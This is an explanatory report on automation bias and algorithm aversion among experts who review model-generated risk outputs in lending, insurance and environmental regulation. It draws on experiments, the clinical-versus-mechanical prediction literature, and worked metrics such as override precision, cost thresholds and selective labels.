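# Automation bias in expert reviews of environmental and financial risk

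## Automated risk outputs and the experts who review them

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of weighing the evidence. It matters in lending, insurance, hazard forecasting and environmental regulation because experts in these fields often start with a model's risk estimate and must then decide what to do with it.

A loan officer at a regional bank might open a bakery's application for a $40,000 loan and find that the bank's software has already estimated a 9 percent chance of default within two years and recommended refusal. The officer has also met the owner, who explained that revenue fell last year because a burst pipe closed the shop for three months. The model's data include the fall in revenue but not the burst pipe.

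The score and the recommendation are both automated risk outputs, meaning any score, forecast, classification, recommendation or written assessment of risk that a model produces. The officer is the reviewer, the expert who can accept, change or reject the output before it takes effect. If the officer lends the money anyway, the loan is an override, a final decision that differs from the automated output. The owner's account of the pipe is soft information, relevant knowledge that is hard to record as data.

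Risk outputs differ in form. A credit score condenses a borrower's history into a number that ranks applicants by their likelihood of default or estimates that likelihood. A hazard forecast gives the chance or expected severity of a flood, storm or avalanche at a given place and time. Insurers use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible hurricanes or earthquakes, apply each to a list of insured buildings and add up the losses. A typical result is the loss that a year's events have a 1-in-200 chance of exceeding. Toxicity models estimate whether a chemical is likely to harm people or wildlife, often from its structure alone. Language models draft documents, such as a credit memo or a summary of an environmental impact statement. A draft may contain no probability, and the reviewer has much more to check than whether a figure looks too high.

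### Three arrangements

A reviewer's control over a decision depends on what happens if the reviewer does not act. At the bakery's bank, the system advises, and no decision is made until the officer makes one. Another bank might let the system decide, sending a refusal at midnight unless the officer blocks it first. An officer there who is busy or away has in effect approved the refusal.

A bank can also let the system's decisions take effect immediately and have people audit a sample of them afterwards. Auditors can find a faulty model and have it fixed. But they are not reviewers in the sense above, because the decisions they check have already taken effect. They also cannot observe whether a bakery would have repaid a loan that the system refused.

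*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, citing Endsley and Kaber (1999), describes full automation as often the best choice for rigid tasks in which the system seldom fails, and contrasts these tasks with decisions in changing environments. According to a NASA lecture on failures of automation, more automation generally brings greater benefits when the system works and greater problems when it does not. The way a system is used may also differ from the formal arrangement. If a loan officer has formal authority over every loan but must clear ninety files by evening, the system in effect makes each decision unless the officer intervenes.

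### Automation bias and its errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues distinguished two kinds of error that follow from it. Skitka calls them commission and omission in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies.

A commission error is acting on an automated output that is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives a financial example from the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system (not an AI system) led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Sub-postmasters run local branches, and users of the system accepted that hundreds of them were thieves, although this was unlikely and there was substantial evidence that the system was wrong.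 A regulator would make a similar error by approving a pesticide because a model predicts that it is harmless to fish, when a field study in the same file reports dead trout.

An omission error occurs when a reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A flood forecaster might issue no warning because the automated guidance raised no alert, although readings from an upstream gauge were rising. A credit analyst might pass forged accounts because the fraud filter did not flag them. A related term, automation complacency, means reduced checking of a system that is usually right. Complacency causes no errors while the outputs are correct, so it can grow for years before anyone sees a consequence.

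One of Skitka's experiments measured both errors. Eighty students performed a simulated flight-monitoring task with 100 events that called for a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this group that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and its instructions contradicted the instruments on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

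Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. By subtraction, they gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it was wrong. The same habit of following the aid produced both the gain and the errors. If those rates held, the aid would stop helping overall once it failed on roughly one event in five. That figure is rough, because people would presumably trust a worse aid less and some mistakes do far more harm than others. The participants were also students doing a computer task, without a professional's experience or liability.

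Blaming every missed problem on poor character or inattention is risky. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe what users of alerting systems do, and that the favoured remedies, training and new procedures, do not address all the causes.

### Why formulas often beat experts

A formula often predicts more accurately than the reviewer who defers to it. The evidence goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, which compared two ways of combining the same facts about a person. Grove and Meehl describe these as the clinical method (informal human judgement) and the mechanical method (a fixed procedure such as an equation) in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

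*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the oldest study that Meehl found, which concerned parole in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 21 factors, such as age and work history, as 0 or 1 and added them up. He compared the totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. Predictions that a man was unlikely to violate parole were right 86 percent of the time for the formula and 85 and 80 percent for the psychiatrists. Predictions that a man was likely to violate parole were right 51 percent of the time for the formula and 30 and 51 percent for the psychiatrists. The formula was therefore slightly more accurate than the better psychiatrist on the first kind of prediction and no more accurate on the second. However, the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the formula gave a prediction for every man.

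Later reviews found the same lopsided pattern. Across 136 comparisons that Grove and colleagues assembled in 2000, mechanical prediction was clearly more accurate in 46 percent, the two methods came within about five percentage points of each other in 48 percent, and clinical judgement was clearly more accurate in under 6 percent. Formulas rarely lose to experts, but they roughly tie about half the time, so the usual summary that formulas beat experts is a little strong. The formulas don't need to be sophisticated. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes extended the finding to "improper" models, which add up the predictors with weights that nobody has optimised, such as equal weights. Burgess's sum of zeros and ones is one such model.

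Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from how the contest is set up. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical recorded data and 8 of them will default. Each prediction *p* is graded by the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and lower scores are better. If everyone in the group must receive the same prediction, the best one is the group's default rate, 0.08, which gives an average score of 0.0736. Suppose an officer with the same data instead assigns 2 percent to half the group and 14 percent to the other half, depending on mood or on the last bad loan, with no relation to who defaults. The officer's predictions still average 8 percent, but the average score worsens to 0.0772. Anyone who judges forecasters by their average scores will prefer the formula, provided that past rates are a good guide to future ones.

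The officer's useless scatter is an example of noise, or inconsistency between judgements that ought to agree. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, a review of Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's *Noise* lists forecasting and insurance among the fields affected. Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *In Praise of Computation*, argue that algorithms tend to outperform experts partly because algorithms avoid noise and many cognitive biases. They see broad implications for assessing health, safety and environmental risks. One bias they discuss is the "law of small numbers", the habit of treating a small sample as if it closely resembled the whole. They connect it with evidence that recent temperatures sway people's beliefs about climate change. A flood planner who relaxes after three dry years is making the same mistake.

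However, applying the evidence from parole and medicine to the environment is an inference. Sunstein and Reisch's new data come from a survey of whether people would choose a human or an algorithm, and respondents were about equally divided. The data do not compare how well environmental experts and formulas perform.

Algorithm aversion is the mistake of rejecting or discounting an automated output that is better than the reviewer's own judgement. Examples include an avalanche forecaster who drops guidance with a better record than his own because it missed one slide, and an underwriter who sets aside a well-tested loss estimate in favour of a hunch. This definition specifies better outputs because usage varies. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, note that people also use the term when nobody knows whether the human or the algorithm is more accurate, and even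 when the human is more accurate, in which case aversion seems sensible.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg and colleagues (2019) found that lay people often preferred algorithmic advice to human advice, while professionals who forecast regularly relied on it less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Reviewers can therefore err either by deferring to an algorithm or by resisting it, and a review that discourages one error may well encourage the other.

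### Where the finding fails

Meehl compared experts and formulas given the same facts, but a loan officer who has interviewed an applicant has more. If the officer's interviews pick out 20 of the 100 applicants, 6 of whom will default, only 2 of the other 80 will default. Predicting 30 percent for the first group and 2.5 percent for the second then gives a score of 0.0615, compared with the formula's 0.0736 (lower is better). Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. He accepted that a clinician could allow for the broken leg when a prediction from the table could not, but replied that someone should count how often such claimed exceptions turn out to be real.

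*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 percent of the American bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, most of them no better than chance. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm. Some reviewers therefore do have private knowledge that improves on a model, but a reviewer's belief that they have it is weak evidence that they do. Loan officers who interview their own clients may have more or less of this knowledge than bail judges, and the bail study does not show which.

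Meehl confined his claim to problems with a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and thought expertise indispensable for open-ended problems. His claim covers predicting whether a borrower will default, but not working out what could go wrong with a dam, nor many of the written assessments that language models now draft.

Recht points out that statistical rules also lose accuracy as populations change, and that medical risk assessments may stay in use unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years. A flood table has the same weakness if rainfall or land use has changed since it was compiled. An expert who has noticed the change has grounds for departing from the table, but Recht adds that when the future resembles nothing in past experience, neither the expert nor the formula can predict it reliably.

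A formula may accurately predict the wrong thing. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Sunstein, 2022) acknowledges that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination through their inputs or through the outcomes their designers choose to predict. *How Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making Is Influencing Environmental Law and Climate Adaptation* (Ziaja) argues that decision tools in environmental law look neutral but embody hidden values that affect equity and democracy. A reviewer who objects on these grounds may be right even if every forecast is well calibrated, and no accuracy score would reveal the problem.

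The record is also mixed within medicine, where much of the evidence arose. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found, from a limited set of studies, that such rules were rarely superior to doctors' judgement and generally traded missed diagnoses against false alarms. The review also notes that these studies tested the rules on their own, and that a rule might perform differently as an aid to a doctor's judgement. This matters to anyone designing a review, because a century of studies comparing formulas with experts cannot show how well an expert does with the formula's answer already on the screen. The bakery's loan officer will be right to follow the score on most files, but it is still unsettled when following it is a mistake and whether the officer can recognise those files in time.

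## Why experts accept outputs they should question

The bakery's loan officer could discover that the score is misleading, because the interview notes mention the burst pipe and a call to the plumber would confirm it. Reviewers in this position often accept the output anyway, for reasons that range from inattention to a realistic fear of blame. Anyone designing a review needs to know which reason applies, because a remedy for one may not address another.

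### Attention and a reliable system

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) set the pattern for measuring automation bias with the flight-monitoring experiment described above. Students with and without an automated aid faced the same events. Those without the aid caught nearly all of the events that it failed to announce, so those events were easy enough to notice.

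Skitka concluded that the presence of an aid, rather than a general tendency to complacency, caused the omission errors. The aided students followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, but this rate cannot be compared with one for students without an aid, who had no wrong instructions to follow.

Professionals also follow incorrect automated instructions. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist instructed pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using it shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

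In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. They argued that both follow from trusting a system more than it deserves, knowingly or not. An officer who has seen the score hold up on two hundred files has little reason to expect a surprise in the next one, and other work is competing for the officer's attention. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey also found that the bias tends to grow when a system recommends an action instead of only supporting the analysis. A screen that shows "9 percent, refuse" is therefore more likely to produce the bias than one that shows only "9 percent".

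Consistent reliability makes automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better model can still let fewer errors through, even if the officer checking it becomes less attentive. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 files in 100 and the officer catches half of the errors, so 5 get through. If a better model is wrong on 4 and the less attentive officer catches only 1, 3 get through.

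Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading a heart tracing or looking for cancer on a scan, so divided attention cannot be the whole explanation.

### The effort of checking

People avoid checking because it takes work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with 2,784 online workers that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. The workers checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could plant errors. Each worker saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted, and four of those came with a wrong figure. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

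Workers who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. They let more errors through, but their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, and that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The extra effort changed the kind of mistake people made more than the number. That could still be worse for an environmental regulator, since accepting a false emissions figure usually does more harm than querying a true one. Any form that requires a written reason for an override but not for an acceptance also makes rejecting a figure more work than accepting it.

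The type of error mattered much more than the extra typing. Workers caught 82 percent of the errors that looked like misspelt numbers and about 77 percent of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of the errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. Only 21 percent recognised that the figure in one table was correct, because this required understanding the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small, but even a large one would not help workers who did not understand the rule. Workers who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier let more errors through.

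Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, treats checking as an economic choice. Suppose that a loan officer who has seen the model's output believes with probability *P* that the borrower will repay. An officer who does no further work picks the likelier outcome and is right with probability *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. Checking guarantees the right answer but costs effort *C*, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. Checking is therefore worth 1 − *C*, and the officer checks only if this exceeds both *P* and 1 − *P*. That condition simplifies to:

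*C* < *P* < 1 − *C*

If *C* is 0.2, the officer checks whenever *P* lies between 20 and 80 percent. If a model is right 75 percent of the time on every kind of file, its output leaves *P* at either 75 or 25 percent, so the officer checks every file and, by assumption, makes no mistakes. A model that is right 85 percent of the time moves *P* to 85 or 15 percent. The officer then stops checking and gets 15 files in 100 wrong, so the better model leads to worse decisions. In Dell'Acqua's full version, the strength of the model's signal varies from file to file, and combined accuracy is perfect when the model is either useless or flawless, but lower in between.

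The experts in this account are acting rationally. With the 85 percent model, the officer gets 0.85 by accepting and 0.80 by checking. But the officer bears the effort of checking, *C*, while the bank bears most of the loss from a bad loan. *C* is also higher for a tired officer, or for an underwriter who has no second catastrophe model to consult.

The paradox holds only if checking reveals the truth, an assumption Dell’Acqua describes as a simplification. If a diligent officer is right only 80 percent of the time, accepting the answers of the model, which is right 85 percent of the time, improves accuracy. The evidence on formulas and experts suggests that this is often the case.

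Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so the recruiters' judgments could be checked. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AI systems, and the instructions stated how accurate the system was. The table covers the 32 applications that followed a practice phase. For recruiters with AI, the times and accuracy are the average without AI plus each system's estimated effect.

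| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85 percent system spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75 percent system, as the model predicts, but they did not open significantly fewer sections. The evidence that they also made worse decisions is weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The 75 percent system had a clearer advantage only on a ten-point scale that also reflected confidence, and even that result was borderline (p ≈ 0.05).

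The figures also fit poorly with the idea that recruiters with the 85 percent system had stopped paying attention. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have been right about 85 percent of the time, not 74. Only about 15 recommendations in 100 were wrong, so at least ten of the roughly 26 mistakes per 100 decisions must have come from rejecting correct advice. The AI's ten-point improvement did not carry through to the recruiters' decisions. This is a strong reason to doubt that buying a better model will by itself improve decisions, but a much weaker reason to deliberately choose a worse one.

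### The pull of a number

A reviewer may put real effort into a file and still end up too close to the model's figure. Anchoring is the tendency of an initial figure to draw later estimates towards it. One measure is the weight of advice:

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. If the officer first estimates the bakery's risk of default at 5 percent, sees the model's estimate of 9 percent and settles on 7 percent, the weight is (7 − 5) / (9 − 5), or 0.5.

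Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In a regression of their final answers, their own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. A ten-second countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48.

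Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is sensible, so a weight near one half is not in itself a mistake. The experts also moved towards the AI's estimates, though by less, when these were further from the truth than their own, which is better evidence of bias. Even this result needs some caution, because no group repeated the task without the AI. An expert who looks at an image a second time may come closer to the truth, and therefore to any AI estimate that roughly tracks the truth, even if they ignore the AI.

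The pathologists in this study made their own estimates first. An officer who opens a file with the score at the top has no initial estimate to compare with the final one, and so cannot notice the score's influence.

### Unequal blame

Some reviewers notice a problem with an output and follow it anyway because doing so is safer for them. Suppose a model recommends refusing a bakery's loan application, and the loan officer doubts the recommendation. If the officer approves the loan and the bakery defaults, the file shows who overrode the model. If the officer refuses a bakery that would have prospered, nobody finds out about the mistake. And if the model recommends a loan that goes bad, the officer can point to the recommendation.

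There is less evidence for this cause than for the others. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. This finding fits a bank whose system sends refusals automatically unless an officer intervenes, but it fits less well where the officer has to sign every decision, because accepting the output is then also an action.

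Jovchevski and colleagues give two examples from other professions. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many doubted that tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. American doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that monitors prescriptions of addictive drugs, risk being seen as "overprescribers" and possibly losing their licence. These examples show that professionals feel pressure to follow such tools, but not how much more blame they attract by overriding them.

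Jovchevski and colleagues do not call the judges' behaviour automation bias, because it comes from the institution's incentives rather than misplaced trust. The judges already doubted the tools, so more evidence of errors would give them no new reason to depart from the recommendations. Responsibility can also encourage checking, as Mosier, Skitka and Heers found among airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation.

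### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias by how the reviewer treats contrary evidence. In the weak form, the reviewer follows the output without consulting accessible evidence against it, as when the officer handling the bakery's loan application never opens the interview notes. In the strong form, the reviewer knows the evidence but sets it aside. For example, the officer reads the notes and believes the owner, but still refuses the loan because the model is usually right.

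Evidence is "accessible" if a competent person in that job could reasonably find it and recognise its importance. An officer with ninety files to clear by evening may have no realistic chance of finding and recognising it. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call the resulting errors automation bias, and the remedy is to assign the officer fewer files.

Their example of the weak form is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. The students made more errors when the system gave wrong advice, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed it. Their example of the strong form is a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024. Players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, and then received advice. Among players who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 44 percent of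 those who received encouraging advice labelled as coming from an AI cooperated, compared with 6 percent in the control group. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

A sceptic could reply that the strong form is often sensible deference by people who doubt their own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that whether trust is justified depends on the system's actual performance, not on the reviewer's confidence. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy but defers to a high-risk score, despite knowing that the model's data contain too few gig workers. The example is persuasive because the officer knows of a specific flaw that affects this applicant. Their further claim that the decision counts as biased if it proves incorrect is less convincing, because a sound policy of deferring to a good model will also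 produce some wrong decisions.

Their other example of strong bias, the pathology study, shows the difficulty. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an expert's estimate moved to the AI's side of 25 percent tumour cells, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Of the 67 times this happened, the change corrected a mistake in 29 and created one in 38. Nobody could tell from any one of those 38 cases alone whether the expert had been unreasonable. The experts had also made their first estimates two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them, so it is unclear whether they knowingly set their own judgement aside.

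Still, the distinction helps in choosing a remedy. For the weak form, a bank can make contrary evidence easier to consult, for example by showing the owner's explanation beside the score. This does not help an officer who has already read the explanation and discounted it. That officer needs a reason to trust the model less on this file, such as a warning that its data do not record temporary closures. Jovchevski and colleagues call such reasons "defeaters". They also propose "reflection machines", tools that prompt users to think again before accepting an output, and expect both to reduce either form of the bias.

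A reviewer can also look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey noted that there was little evidence on whether people who follow wrong advice give contrary information too little weight or fail to process it. Asking reviewers may not settle this, because pilots who described their decisions to Mosier and colleagues tended to "remember" expected signals that had never appeared. An officer's signed statement that the notes were read is therefore weak evidence that the officer considered them.

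### Whether expertise protects

Much of the alarming evidence comes from people who were not experts. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies of AI systems that support data analysis, most of which explain their recommendations. Nine found automation bias and four did not. All four that found none had tested experts on tasks from their own field. Among those that found it, five had used online workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and two had given experts tasks unlike their normal work. Three had tested experts on realistic tasks, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. (The breakdown adds up to ten studies, not nine.)

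Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that motivation explains much of the difference, since online workers earn more by finishing quickly. Knowledge could explain it equally well, and these comparisons cannot separate the two. The survey's findings should also concern lenders and flood forecasters, because most of the studies that found bias involved predicting the future from incomplete data, as estimating risk does.

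Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials.

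The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the groups differed in other ways. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52 percent, close to what guessing between two answers would produce. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and a statistical adjustment may not fully account for that difference. The public also took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. And because cadets are students, the result is better evidence about selection and training than about long experience.

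More than half of the pathologists had over 15 years in the field. As a group, the pathologists made 38 harmful changes in 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. This figure is not comparable to the cadets' 8.3 percent or the flight students' 65 percent, because the 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right. The share of wrong AI estimates that misled a pathologist must have been higher than 7 percent.

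More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but relying less helps only when the AI is wrong. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the nearly perfect system raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points for less experienced recruiters but only 11 for more experienced ones. Experience also does not reliably stop people from deferring to automation when they should not. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every experience level, and another study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

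For bankers and environmental scientists, the most important difference may be that outputs are harder to check. The pathologists and cadets had the relevant evidence in front of them and could examine it in seconds. A loan officer may need to call a supplier, and a scientist reviewing a groundwater model may need samples from a new well. Bankers and environmental scientists also learn more slowly from their mistakes, because a loan can take years to default and contamination can take decades to appear.

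Expertise should help most when an output breaks a rule that the expert knows. An emissions accountant would presumably catch far more than the 31 percent of conceptual errors that Beck's online workers caught. Expertise will probably help less when an output puts a default risk at 9 percent instead of the correct 4 percent, because both numbers look plausible. Even a banker with twenty years' experience would have to contact the borrower to find the error.

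## How to measure misplaced reliance

The easiest way to measure a loan officer's use of a model is to calculate the agreement rate, the share of all automated outputs that the officer accepts. This rate doesn't show whether the officer accepts the right outputs, though a manager may want it lower for fear of automation bias or higher for fear of algorithm aversion.

### Two loan officers and one model

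Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no loan recommendations and 80 are wrong, meaning that it recommends a loan that will default or turns down a borrower who would repay. Reviewer A overrides 70 recommendations, of which 30 were wrong and 40 were right, so A corrects 30 errors and introduces 40 new ones. A also accepts the remaining 50 wrong recommendations. Reviewer B reviews the same 1,000 files, overrides only 40 recommendations, and also corrects 30 errors.

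| Measure | Calculation | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | outputs accepted ÷ all outputs | 930/1,000 = 93% | 960/1,000 = 96% |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 50/80 = 62.5% | 50/80 = 62.5% |
| Under-reliance rate | correct outputs overridden ÷ all correct outputs | 40/920 = 4.3% | 10/920 = 1.1% |
| Override precision | overrides that correct an error ÷ all overrides | 30/70 = 42.9% | 30/40 = 75% |
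| Final errors | wrong outputs accepted + correct outputs overridden | 50 + 40 = 90 | 50 + 10 = 60 |

The model alone would have made 80 errors. A therefore makes the bank's decisions worse and B makes them better, although B agrees with the model more often. In general:

final errors = model's errors − overrides that correct an error + overrides that introduce one

When all errors are equally harmful, a reviewer helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. The agreement rate shows how many overrides there were, but not how many were right. A reviewer with A's agreement rate of 93 percent could leave as few as 10 errors if all 70 overrides were right, or as many as 150 if all were wrong.

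The other rates can also mislead on their own. A and B have the same over-reliance rate, so a bank that tracked only this rate would think them equally good. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found a similar imbalance in 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, of which 13 reported over-reliance but only 8 reported under-reliance. Under-reliance accounts for 40 of A's 90 errors even though its rate is only 4.3 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for over-reliance, because the lower rate applies to 920 files and the higher one to only 80.

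### When a wrong override costs little

Some errors cost far more than others. Let *b* be the loss that a correct override avoids, *c* the loss that a wrong one causes, and *p* the chance that the override is right. On average the override gains *pb* and loses (1 − *p*)*c*, so it pays when:

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a bank loses $20,000 when a borrower defaults and earns $2,000 when one repays. An officer who refuses a loan that the model recommended saves the bank $20,000 if right and gives up $2,000 if wrong. In units of $2,000, *b* is 10 and *c* is 1, so the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1 percent. If all of A's overrides were refusals of this kind, the 30 correct ones would save 300 units and the 40 wrong ones would cost 40, leaving the bank 260 units better off even though A made more errors than the model. An environmental regulator who orders extra tests that usually turn out to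 be unnecessary may be acting just as sensibly.

The threshold is much higher for approving a loan that the model would refuse. The officer stands to gain 1 unit and lose 10, and so needs to be at least 90.9 percent sure of repayment. If all of B's overrides were of this kind, the bank would lose 70 units despite B's 75 percent precision. Approving the bakery's loan would be such an override. The model's estimate of a 9 percent risk of default puts the loan almost exactly at break-even, so if the story of the burst pipe lowers the estimated risk to 5 percent, the officer should lend.

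Overrides in the two directions therefore need separate counts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, recommended this in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). Its high-side override rate is the share of applicants scoring above the cut-off whom the bank refuses, and its low-side rate is the share scoring below it whom the bank approves. If the model recommends 700 approvals and 300 refusals, and A refuses 45 of the 700 and approves 25 of the 300, the high-side rate is 6.4 percent and the low-side rate is 8.3 percent. The OCC withdrew this guidance in April 2026 when it issued *Model Risk Management* (2026), but the distinction is still useful.

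Under the 1997 guidance, banks were also supposed to sort overrides by reason (bank policy, information the model lacked, or "gut feeling") and track how each kind performed. Separate tracking matters because precision is an average across overrides, while the cost threshold applies to each one. An officer whose refusals are right 40 percent of the time overall may be right only 5 percent of the time on one type of refusal, and should stop making that type.

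The threshold is only as good as the costs used to set it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that bad loans mostly hurt the lender, while wrongful refusals mostly hurt the applicant. A bank that sets *c* at the $2,000 it loses from a wrongful refusal leaves out the harm to the bakery.

The same reasoning shows when checking is worth the time. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a draft took 27 minutes, and each missed error resulted in a loss of 600 minutes. Full checking therefore saved time when more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error.

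### Outcomes that nobody observes

The example assumes that somebody knows which 80 recommendations were wrong. A real bank can find out only for the loans it makes, because a refused loan can never default. This problem, in which making one decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome of the alternative, is called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named it and used bail as the example. A court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases them.

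D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company. When the AI and a human loan officer disagreed, repayment records showed which of them was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because refused loans had no repayment records.

The gap can leave a bank with little idea of how well an officer uses the model. Suppose that 10 of the 25 borrowers whom A approved against the model's advice repay. The bank never learns whether the 45 applicants whom A refused against its advice would have repaid, so A's override precision could be anywhere from 10/70 (14 percent) to 55/70 (79 percent). The bank also can't calculate the over-reliance rate, because it doesn't learn whether the applicants whom A and the model both turned down would have repaid.

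The bank might try to estimate the missing outcomes from the repayment records of similar applicants who got loans. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that selective labels are harder to handle when the decision-maker has information that the data lack. If A refused the 45 applicants because their interviews went badly, they were probably riskier than approved applicants with identical records, and the bank would underestimate A's skill.

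Hazard forecasters have less trouble with selective labels, since their decisions don't affect whether a river floods. But severe events are rare. A ten-year record has about a 95 percent chance of containing no year with a 1-in-200 loss, so it can hardly show whether an insurer's reviewers were right to change the estimate of that loss.

Lenders also have to wait for loan outcomes. According to the 1997 guidance, the quality of new borrowers normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent, and for some kinds of small-business lending it takes several quarters or years to accumulate enough bad loans for a test. By then the bank may have replaced the model, or the officer may have left.

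### Recording a judgement first

Even a complete record of outcomes would not show why A accepted 50 wrong recommendations, because A might have made many of the same mistakes without the model. To find out, the bank can ask officers to record a decision before they see the model's output. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of their 22 studies.

Recording the person's judgement before they see the output makes two further measures possible, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who was right at first kept that answer when the output was wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who was wrong at first switched to the right answer when the output was right. Both leave out cases in which the first judgement and the output agreed, because these cannot show whether the person was deferring.

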